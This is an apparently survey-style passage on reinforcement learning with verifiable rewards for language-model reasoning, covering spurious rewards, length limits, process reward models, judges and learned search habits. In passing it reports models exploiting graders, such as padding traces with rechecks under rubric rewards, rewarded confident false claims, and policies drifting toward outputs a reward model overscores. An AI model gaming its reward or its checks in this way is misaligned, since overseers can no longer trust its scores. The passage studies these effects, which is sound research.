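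Adding these features to the base model's activity, without training it, raised accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to be in the required format, about the same as the 17.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. The share of answers in that format rose from 9% to 60%, but accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. So most of this early gain came from putting answers in a form the checker could find.

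Training had a larger effect when Du and colleagues continued it for 2,000 more steps: accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They also took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model got right only after training and sampled its base model 64 times on each. The base model solved all 29. These problems were fairly easy for it, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt, so the result provides little evidence about problems at the limit of what a model can do.

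#### Learning from rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that rewards unrelated to the answer can also raise scores. Their explanation, as Du and colleagues summarise it, is that such rewards bring out tendencies the model already had from pre-training.

It is strange because a model shouldn't, on average, learn anything from a random reward. If a coin toss decides which outputs get a 1, right and wrong outputs receive the same average advantage, and the updates cancel in the idealised calculation. A lasting improvement has to come from something other than the information in the reward.

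One possible source of the accuracy gain is the limit on how far each update can move the policy. Suppose training stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20%. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches it, because a 20% rise would take it to 108%. The limit on decreases applies to both tokens. Random updates can therefore make common tokens slightly more common, which raises accuracy if the model's usual approach is good.

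That requires a model with good habits to strengthen. These habits can be simple. In the experiments above, one opening word recovered a third of the gain on AIME, and better formatting more than tripled a score. Memorised test questions could have a similar effect, because pushing a model towards its most confident output would also bring out memorised answers. The dependence on the model fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that Qwen tolerated far more wrong answers in the answer key than Llama did.

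Correct rewards may still be useful, but a gain on one model family over the untrained base model doesn't show that the model learned from right answers. A better comparison would also train the same model with random rewards and subtract that run's gain.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang tackles another easy source of gains, the limit on output length. A model that is still writing when it reaches the limit scores zero, however good its reasoning was. Pass@1 is therefore a product:

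pass@1 = (share of answers finished) × (share of finished answers that are right)

Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a pass@1 of 48%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right, for 76.5%. Of the 28.5-point gain, Yang would attribute 25.5 points to finishing and 3 to reliability. His full method also separates out a third part, which he calls reach. It is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model finished all eight and got every one wrong. He subtracts the second score because eight failures can easily be bad luck.

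Yang applied this to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on physics and mathematics problems. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. The next table gives the average change on physics, in percentage points, when each model has its own training limit instead.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose base model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
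| Sixteen whose base model usually finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All twenty | +1.7 | +2.6 |

The twenty models had an average reach of 0.3 points, and none exceeded 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and found that just five showed a real difference in physics. He had extra samples for 121 of the problems. The base model solved 87 of these when it got 56 more attempts. For another 22, the difference disappeared when he generated new answers from both models, and for 9, the answers differed only in form. That left three real differences, and the other two came from the remaining 23 problems.

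He then asked whether reliability gains came from new steps. For 40 problems that the base model solved only sometimes, he used language models to compare a right answer from the trained model with a wrong one from the base model and find the step that made the difference. In 12 cases, only the grading or the form of the answer differed. In the rest, the language models identified 26 decisive steps, all of which they also found in the base model's other attempts. For 17 of the 26, even the base model's wrong answers stated the step but failed to carry it through. This is close to the example of 20 steps that each become more reliable. However, no person checked these particular findings.

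All twenty models started from bases that had already learned to write long traces, mostly through distillation. If distillation expands what a model can solve, as Yue and colleagues found, reinforcement learning may have had less left to add. The small reach is therefore better evidence about reinforcement learning as a second stage of training than about reinforcement learning on models that haven't learned to write long traces. Yue and colleagues also tested a few distilled models, but their mathematics experiments mostly started from models without this preparation.

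The definition of reach is also strict. If the base model never solves a problem but leaves even one of its eight attempts unfinished, the gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain where the base model usually finished and a third where it often ran out of tokens. Even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models got right. Counting these problems as reach would lift it above 2 points for only one model, ProRL v2, whose reach would be 6.7 points.

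The effect of scale is also an open question, because only two of the models had more than 7 billion parameters. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion had greater reach than any smaller model, but most of the largest model's reach disappeared under a more lenient grader.

### Evidence that training can build something new

ProRL v2 is an exception because it used unusually long training. Its predecessor, ProRL, is one of the main pieces of evidence against Yue and colleagues. ProRL argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling. This is plausible because small improvements in the reliability of each step can add up, and because the formatting changes that Du and colleagues tracked came well before the gains in reasoning.

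Yang's measurements only partly support this. ProRL v2, which was trained for 3,000 steps on data that included some science questions, accounts for two of the five physics problems that held up. It also reliably solved three problems that its base model got wrong in all eight attempts, while the base model reliably solved none that ProRL v2 always got wrong. But at ProRL v2's own limit of 8,000 tokens, its entire gain on physics came from finishing its answers more often. Across the models whose training length Yang knew, longer training didn't predict greater reach.

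#### Combining skills

Suppose a model can reverse a word and can replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but fails when asked to do one after the other. If reinforcement learning makes it do this reliably, even on new words, has it learned a new skill or used two old ones? *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) argues that language models do learn new skills in reinforcement learning, by composing old ones. Yuan and colleagues used artificial tasks so that they could control which skills the model already had.

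Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further and checked every step their model wrote. They trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". During pre-training, the model saw only single rule applications, one after another. In the reinforcement learning stage, it had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, and it was rewarded only for a well-formed answer that ended in the right letter.

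They also limited outputs to 256 tokens. Most of the problems needed more tokens than that to solve by applying the rules one at a time, so the model needed shortcuts. One valid shortcut is to turn "bae" into "a", which applies both rules in a single step.

The base model rarely solved the harder problems. The table gives its results for five difficulty levels, with 16 problems each. Training used only levels 1 to 3.

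| Attempts | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |

Before GRPO, the model had no success in 16,384 attempts at each of the two hardest levels. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after GRPO it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 iterations it began to use combined steps more often, and by about 12,500 these were more common than single ones. By the end, most of the combined steps were ones it had used earlier in training, so it had built up a set of reusable shortcuts.

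Training only on successful outputs, as STaR does, improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, apparently because successful outputs can contain invalid steps, which the model learns to copy. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 outputs succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Training only on the successes teaches the model to copy the two that contain the shortcut and ignores the nine failures that contain it. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58, so the outputs that contain the shortcut have a total weight of −1.73, which makes the model less likely to use the shortcut.

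#### How new are the new steps?

This is the clearest evidence of the three that reinforcement learning can produce something the base model almost never produces. But much of the difficulty comes from the 256-token limit. With a higher limit, the base model might solve some of these problems one rule at a time, in which case part of the gain would count as finishing under Yang's definitions.

Besides learning to write less, the model learned valid steps that had never appeared as single steps in its pre-training data. These steps follow logically from rules it already knew, but so does most of what mathematicians discover. If nothing built from known parts counted as new, very little of what any person or model learns would be new.

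Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO training, it found valid shortened solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. The shortcuts worked with new variable names and on one type of pattern that training had never required.

This result and Yang's may both be right for their own settings. Qwen and similar models were trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, so most useful combinations of steps in a textbook problem probably already appear somewhere in their outputs. The small transformer had seen only single rules, so it had many useful combinations left to find. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed how often the model saw reductions during pre-training, different shortcuts emerged later. If this explanation is right, RLVR should add the most where a model has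 learned the individual steps well but has rarely seen them together.

### Other tasks and stronger models

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov et al., 2026) tested Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on tasks from cognitive psychology. These models have a thinking mode, which writes a long trace before answering, and a direct mode. *NeuReasoner* used the direct mode but guided it through separate prompts, such as one to break up the question and another to check the answer. With a large enough model, this matched or beat the thinking mode on arithmetic, programming and some tasks about probability and reward. It did worse on tasks about taking risks and deciding under uncertainty, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines whose payouts change.

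This does not by itself show that training adds more in some areas than in others, because both modes use the same weights, which had already gone through Qwen's post-training. Javadov and colleagues show what prompting can bring out of a trained model, which may be more than it could have brought out before that training.

It is also hard to tell where the strongest models' abilities come from. In a fixed-budget run by the research organisation Epoch AI in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Solving an open problem is good evidence that a model did more than recall a published proof, but it doesn't show whether the ability came from pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or the extra computation used while answering.

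To credit reinforcement learning, someone would have to run the model from just before that stage on the same 68 problems with the same budget. Even then, if the earlier model failed, that would only show that its success rate was too low to detect with that budget. Repeating the test with a thousand attempts per problem would be much harder than on AIME, because open problems have no answer key and a mathematician or proof checker would have to examine up to 68,000 attempted proofs.

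## Giving credit to individual reasoning steps

An outcome reward gives every token in a trace the same advantage, including tokens in steps that did nothing or made things worse. Credit assignment is the problem of identifying which steps caused a success or a failure. In an earlier example, a judge that confirmed each correct step made a 20-step solution far easier to find. Such judges are hard to build, and some researchers argue that training doesn't need them.

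### Validity, progress and resemblance

A step reward may measure validity (whether the step follows from what came before), progress (how much the step changes the chance of a right answer) or resemblance (whether the step matches one in an approved solution).

These can differ even on a short trace. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving the primes question before it writes anything, and the approved solution lists the primes and then finds the pairs 3 + 17 and 7 + 13. The chances below are invented.

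| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Valid | Progress | Matches the approved solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Says what a prime is | 0.3 | Yes | 0 | No |
| 2. Lists the eight primes | 0.6 | Yes | +0.3 | Yes |
| 3. Adds the first seven and gets 48 | 0.2 | No | −0.4 | No |
| 4. Adds them again and gets 58 | 0.9 | Yes | +0.7 | No |

If V is the chance of success from a given point, the progress credit for a step is

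credit = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

An outcome reward gives all four steps the same credit. If the trace ends in the correct answer, 77, and 30% of the sampled outputs are right, GRPO gives each step an advantage of +1.53, including the wrong addition. If the model instead makes a mistake at the end and writes 76, each step gets −0.65, including the repair.

The progress credits add up to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and any other route between the same two values would give the same total. A model therefore gains nothing overall by making a mistake and repairing it, or by adding filler that leaves V unchanged. If every valid step earned a reward, however, a model could earn more by adding true but useless statements.

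A progress reward can give credit to mistakes, though. In the earlier trace with cancelling errors, counting 9 as prime made up for leaving out 2 and 7, so that error would get positive credit. A resemblance reward, by contrast, gives no credit to a correct step, such as step 4, that uses another method.

### Labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to mark the first major mistake in a model's solutions to GSM8K problems. Every step before the mistake counted as right, and the mistake and every step after it counted as wrong. After the researchers removed about 20% of the data for poor agreement or ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

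They used the labels to train a process reward model, or PRM, which predicts at each step whether the solution is right so far. An outcome reward model, or ORM, learns only from whether final answers were right. Both reward models then helped to train a 70-billion-parameter model by repeated filtering and fine-tuning, as in STaR. In the table, "trace error" is the share of right answers whose trace contains a step that human raters judged wrong. In every row, a reward model also picked the final output from 96 samples.

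| Starting point | What training selected for | Trace error (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | Right final answers | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | High ORM score | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Right final answers | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | High ORM score | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | High PRM score | 3.8 | 12.9 |

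Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They count human-written solutions as process feedback, and step labels made no visible difference once the model had learned from those solutions. The measurements are also noisy. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to see an error and 22.8% if one was enough. Oddly, the ORM's predictions agreed better with the step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on, which may be peculiar to GSM8K.

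*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral. They could rate a technically valid but unhelpful step neutral, so the labels partly measured usefulness. A whole solution's score was the product of the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct.

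When the PRM was used to choose among many solutions from a model based on GPT-4, the chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the PRM and ORM were trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human labellers to label them. The models trained on step labels again did better than those trained on outcome labels.

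They deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results show only that a PRM is good at choosing among finished solutions. Training against a PRM is a harder test because the policy can drift towards outputs that the PRM scores too highly.

Human labels are also expensive. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) notes that hiring experts to mark every step is hard to scale. The resulting models don't always generalize, either. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing PRMs typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

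### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd replaced human labellers with sampling. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), Math-Shepherd generates several continuations from each partial solution and labels the latest step by the share of them that reach the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) then learns to predict these labels.

VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, samples continuations during reinforcement learning and uses the resulting estimates directly. According to *Attention as a Compass* (2025), such methods avoid training a PRM alongside the policy and reduce the risk that the policy will exploit the PRM's errors. They suit text because software can restart a model from any point in a trace. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a robot usually can't return to an earlier state.

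The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Suppose a training step uses 512 traces, as DeepSeek's did, and each trace has only four reasoning steps. Sampling 16 continuations after every reasoning step would take 32,768 extra outputs, and the estimates would still be rough. For step 2 in the table above, whose true credit is +0.3, the standard error would be 0.17. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 180 continuations before the step and another 180 after it.

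Sampling can also mislabel steps. After the wrong addition in step 3, each continuation still has a 20% chance of recovering. If a labeller accepts a step whenever at least one of eight continuations succeeds, this wrong step passes 83% of the time. The labeller will also reject a valid step in a proof if the model can't finish the proof from there.

These estimates depend on which model writes the continuations. If the model in training fails from every point, all its values are 0 and no step earns credit. *Rewarding Progress*, by Setlur and colleagues, proposes measuring progress under a second policy instead. A very strong second policy would hardly help, because it would succeed from almost anywhere, even after a bad step. The second policy has to be strong enough to make use of a good step, but not so strong that it would succeed without it. Even then, it may reward a step that the model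 in training can't build on.

PRIME trains an outcome reward model and uses that model's token probabilities to derive a reward for each token, so it needs neither step labels nor extra continuations. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes how PRIME keeps updating this model during training and combines the token rewards with the outcome reward.

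### Grading models and rubrics

Developers can also ask a language model to grade the trace, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the question. Rubrics as Rewards (RaR) adds up the grades and applies the total to the whole trace. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly one score fits all the steps by having a grader check every step in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B in its direct mode. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were right.

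Their own method assigns each rubric item to a step:

1. GPT-5 writes several solutions to each training problem, compares its successes with its failures, and produces a rubric. The items describe good practice, known mistakes and optional extras such as cross-checking.
2. During training, a grader decides which items apply to a trace and which step each one concerns.
3. The method compares each step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in other traces for the question.
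4. Each token receives the usual outcome advantage plus its own step's adjustment.

The comparison in point 3 assumes that step 3 of one trace does roughly the same job as step 3 of another, which may not be true if the traces use different methods.

A model trained with RaR can also learn to write what the grader scores highly. On AIME 2025, such a model kept rewriting and rechecking its steps in 48.1% of its outputs, often without finishing. With step-wise rubrics, the share was 26.5%. Xie and colleagues argue that keeping the two parts of the advantage separate removes the incentive for this, but the behavior persisted, and the rubric adjustment can still make a padded step more likely.

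For tasks with no answer key, such as medical advice, *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward for each token from a single verdict. A frozen copy of the original model judges whether the response meets a criterion. One backward pass through that copy, the calculation normally used to find gradients, then estimates how much each token contributed to the verdict, and the method divides the reward accordingly. This takes little compute, but it measures influence on the judge, so a confident false claim that helped to win approval would earn a large share of the reward.

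Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, reward general habits of problem-solving. The model must list the knowledge it needs, write a plan, and then follow it. Its reward is the sum of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Knowledge: the share of required facts that the model lists at the start or recovers later.
- Regulation: a(1 − 0.3s), where a is how closely the reasoning follows the plan, and s is 1 if the model took a shortcut around it.
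- Correctness: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

This process reward is a sum for the whole trace, so it doesn't show which step deserves credit. It can also rank a wrong answer above a right one. For example, a trace that lists every required fact and follows its plan perfectly but reaches a wrong answer scores 2.0, while one that lists half the facts, follows its plan loosely (a = 0.4) and reaches the right answer scores 1.9. To compute the reward, GPT-5.1 had to write the required facts for about 32,000 training examples, and a 397-billion-parameter model graded eight responses to each.

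Graders are often lenient about logic. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that when OpenAI's o4-mini failed to notice an altered step, it tended to call the step "a valid next step", apparently because it sounded plausible. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution omitted the rule it needed to reach its conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model graders accepted it, perhaps because they supplied the missing rule themselves. Errors like these are a reason to keep the outcome reward as well. *VeriGate* (2026) recommends keeping it because a reliable answer checker is much harder to exploit than a learned model of good steps.

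### Whether right answers are enough

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that an outcome reward already favours sound reasoning. Their theorem uses three quantities for a given question:

- p is the share of traces that are sound, meaning logically accurate and complete. (In earlier sections, p was the acceptance rate.)
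- α is the chance that a sound trace leads to a right answer.
- β is the chance that an unsound trace does.

Take p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2. Of 100 outputs, 30 are sound, and 27 of those are right. The other 70 are unsound, and 14 of those are right. The mean reward is therefore 0.41, and the standard deviation σ is √(0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.49. With GRPO, the average advantages are

sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ ≈ +1.00

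unsound traces: −p(α − β)/σ ≈ −0.43

On average, the update makes sound traces more likely even though nobody checks the individual steps. The proof requires only that α is greater than β and that the group of samples is large enough to give stable averages. This is much like the condition Barzilai and colleagues set for individual steps.

The example is fairly realistic. The counts that Xie and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B imply p ≈ 0.21, α ≈ 0.92 and β ≈ 0.25. But these figures pool many problems, and the theorem requires a gap between α and β on each question separately. Pooling widens the gap because easy problems produce both more sound traces and more right answers.

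With p still at 0.3, the next table shows what happens when unsound traces succeed more often.

| Case | α | β | Sound traces | Unsound traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses rarely pass | 0.9 | 0.2 | +1.00 | −0.43 |
| Yes-or-no question | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.25 |
| Shortcut beats careful work | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.28 | +0.12 |

In the last case, careful reasoning often ends in a mistake or runs out of tokens, while a shortcut usually gives the expected answer. Training then makes sound reasoning rarer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases from pre-training can produce such cases and that developers may need other methods to correct them.

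The theorem's argument applies to any feature that tends to accompany right answers. Training makes that feature more likely, whether or not it is good reasoning. The paper uses the same argument, with "long" in place of "sound", to explain why R1-Zero's outputs grew longer.

Another limit appears after many updates. In the example, 14 of the 41 right answers came from unsound traces. If that mix stays the same, as in Dymetman's optimum for a single question, the share of sound traces can never pass 66% (27 of 41). When the odds of a right answer have risen tenfold, 58% of the traces are sound, and β, the share of unsound traces that reach the right answer, has climbed from 0.2 to 0.71.

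Wen and colleagues expect β to fall instead. This could happen if a bad method that works on one question fails on others. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and had another model judge the traces. Among right answers, the share with traces the judge approved rose steadily from the first training steps, which supports their view. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, and the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the traces.

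### CoT-pass@k and its judge

If many right answers rest on bad reasoning, pass@k overstates the base model's reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples has both a right answer and a sound trace. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c counts only outputs that meet both conditions. If two of eight outputs have the right answer but only one of those has a sound trace, pass@4 is 0.79 and CoT-pass@4 is 0.50.

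One experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each reasoning trace three times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up in pass@k but stayed well behind in CoT-pass@k, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model's advantage in CoT-pass@k was less apparent on two easier tests and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

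Their examples show real flaws. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which the problem doesn't say, and still got the right answer, 480.

Others who read traces by hand found fewer right answers that rested on flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning traces for most of the hard problems their base model solved, and *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that valid reasoning supported most right answers in a random sample, especially at larger k.

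The automatic judge is the measure's weakest part. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested it and two larger judges by damaging 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. They used the original judging prompt with two added lines about language. The table gives the share of solutions each judge accepted.

| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3.6 (%) | Original judge (%) |
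|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number altered in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer altered | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| The wrong answer used throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Altering a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference. Deleting the last quarter of the trace while keeping the answer lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges rejected most wrong answers but accepted them more often when the trace agreed with the wrong answer. The original judge accepted most wrong answers whether or not the trace agreed.

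Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps, so a judge might reasonably have treated some of the changes as typing errors. That doesn't explain why the larger judges preferred solutions that repeated the error throughout.

They also found that CoT-pass@k now adds little to pass@k. At 64 attempts, pass@k exceeded CoT-pass@k by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their main judge approved 61.6% of the older models' right answers and 94.8% of the newer models'. The judge must therefore be responding to something in the older traces, possibly bad reasoning. But the judge misses planted errors, so the AIME results of Wen and colleagues are only weak evidence that RLVR made reasoning sounder.

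### Direct comparisons

Recent comparisons mostly favour finer rewards. The differences below are in percentage points or points on the test's own scale.

| Source | Model | Test | Finer reward | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | Steps that match a reference | Final answer only | +10.0 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Six mathematics tests | Rubric score for each step | One rubric score per trace | +3.6 |
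| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Six mathematics tests | Rubric score for each step | One rubric score per trace | +2.8 |
| *Grad2Reward* | Llama-3.1-8B | ResearchQA | Verdict divided among tokens | Best method with one score per response | +1.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Ten science and medical tests | Knowledge, plan and answer | DAPO | +2.6 |

All the gains come from the methods' own developers or from small experiments, and several of the finer rewards contain extra information. The knowledge lists from GPT-5.1, for example, give the model being trained much more information than an answer key would. *Grad2Reward* is a cleaner test of credit assignment, because it only divides up a verdict that the coarser methods also use, and its gain is the smallest in the table.

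Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report the largest gain in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, the most direct comparison of outcome and process rewards. They trained a 500-million-parameter model with GRPO and changed only the reward. Their process reward measured resemblance to a reference solution, as the share of steps whose calculation matched one in that solution. It raised accuracy to 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for the outcome reward. Mixtures with 90% and 50% process reward fell in between, while a mixture with 10% reached 49.3%, lower than either reward alone. Each result comes from a single run.

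The paper's results table contradicts the claim in its abstract that the process reward also made traces more valid and closer to the reference length. On 45 test questions, 22% of the process-trained model's traces were valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the untrained one. The process-trained model's traces were also the furthest from the reference length, often because they repeated steps, even though the reward penalised traces more than 1.5 times the reference length. The mixture with 90% process reward had the most valid traces, at 60%, and an accuracy of 61.1%.

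## Learning how to search and when to stop

Most rewards for individual steps penalize wrong steps, but solving a hard problem usually requires trying things that fail before finding one that works. A model can learn what finished solutions look like or learn a procedure for finding them: trying an approach, checking it, going back, setting smaller goals and stopping at a sensible point.

### A solution and the search behind it

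Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give an example from the number game Countdown. The player has to combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 by arithmetic to reach 32. The clean solution is one line:

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

A search record also includes failed attempts. In the invented example below, a solution must use each number exactly once.

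| Search record | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| 25 + 4 + 3 = 32, but that leaves out 30. | Verification |
| Drop that. 30 + 25 = 55, and taking off 3 and 4 leaves 48. Too high, so drop that too. | Backtracking |
| 32 is 8 × 4, and 4 is available. | Backward chaining |
| So first make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Subgoal setting |
| 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. | Calculation |
| 8 × 4 = 32, with every number used. Stop. | Verification |

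A model trained on the clean solution has to predict "30 − 25" as its first step with nothing before it to explain that choice, whereas the search record gives the reason before that step.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a small transformer from scratch on records like this, which simple solver programs produced by writing out their Countdown searches as text, mistakes included. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), only 57% of the 500,000 records reached the target. Training on them still gave 25% higher accuracy than training on the best solution paths alone. After fine-tuning, the models solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the solver programs could solve. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) extended this approach by inserting steps of the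 best solution into the model's own searches as subgoals.

*Beyond A\** (Lehnert et al., 2024) did something similar with A\*, a classic search algorithm that always extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. Its model, Searchformer, learned from text that listed every state A\* added to or removed from its search. Searchformer found the best solution to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles and took up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it had learned from.

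Worked solutions to mathematics problems leave out the search too, as Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, which only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, but its opening construction makes little sense to anyone who doesn't already know how the proof ends. Xiang and colleagues describe the process as

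question → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, answer)

Here the s's are the steps of the written solution and the z's are the thoughts that led to it. The paper calls the z's the meta chain of thought and proposes training models to write them out before the solution. An earlier section treated the trace as a hidden variable. In this account, the search that produced the trace is hidden even when the dataset includes the trace.

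The proposed recipe is to run a search algorithm on top of a language model, turn the resulting tree into text, fine-tune on that text, and then apply reinforcement learning. The data is expensive, since a search tree for a single competition problem took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

The evidence for ordinary language models was still thin. Xiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on examples with zero to seven attempts before a correct solution. The model learned to make more attempts at harder problems, averaging 2.45 solutions on the easiest level of MATH and 5.84 on the hardest, but its accuracy rose by only 2% in the best run. They also describe a study in which a 124-million-parameter model improved from 78% to 94% on hard mathematics problems when its training text contained many wrong steps, each followed by a backtracking marker and the correction.

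### Four habits

R1-Zero learned to check and retry without training on search records written to teach those skills, though its base model had seen many reasoning traces. Other models fail to learn this from the same kind of reward. In the 2025 paper that supplied the puzzle above, Gandhi and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning procedure. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

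Another language model counted four habits in the outputs: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen's outputs contained more of all four than Llama's, and more than even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's.

To find out whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama on examples that showed the habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. Fine-tuning on examples with an empty trace, or with placeholder tokens of the same length, left it at 30 to 35%, so extra tokens alone didn't help.

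Examples that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. Such an example might correctly reject five bad combinations but miss the good one. This result makes sense if the examples make checking and backtracking common enough for reinforcement learning to work with, and the reward then favors the uses that lead to right answers.

Llama also matched Qwen's improvement after continued training on general mathematical web text filtered for the four habits. This suggests that the priming examples, which all came from Countdown, did not help only by teaching Llama about the game. The study's main limit is its choice of task, because a Countdown answer can be checked with one line of arithmetic. Checking a proof can be as hard as writing it, and examples of careless checking might do harm there.

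### Rewarding progress within a trace

Habits like these help when a model is better at checking than at solving, according to Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. A model that recognises every mistake and tries up to three times succeeds 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time, while one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones gains nothing from the extra attempts. If checking works, longer chains of attempts earn more reward, so training makes them more common. A trained model may eventually write chains that the base model almost never would.

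In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar use this to reconcile the two sides of the sharpening debate. They accept that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens when training uses narrow data, a 0-or-1 reward and a token limit below about 8,000. That limit leaves little room for a second attempt, so the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat whatever already succeeded. They think going beyond sharpening requires training that encourages the model to chain its skills together.

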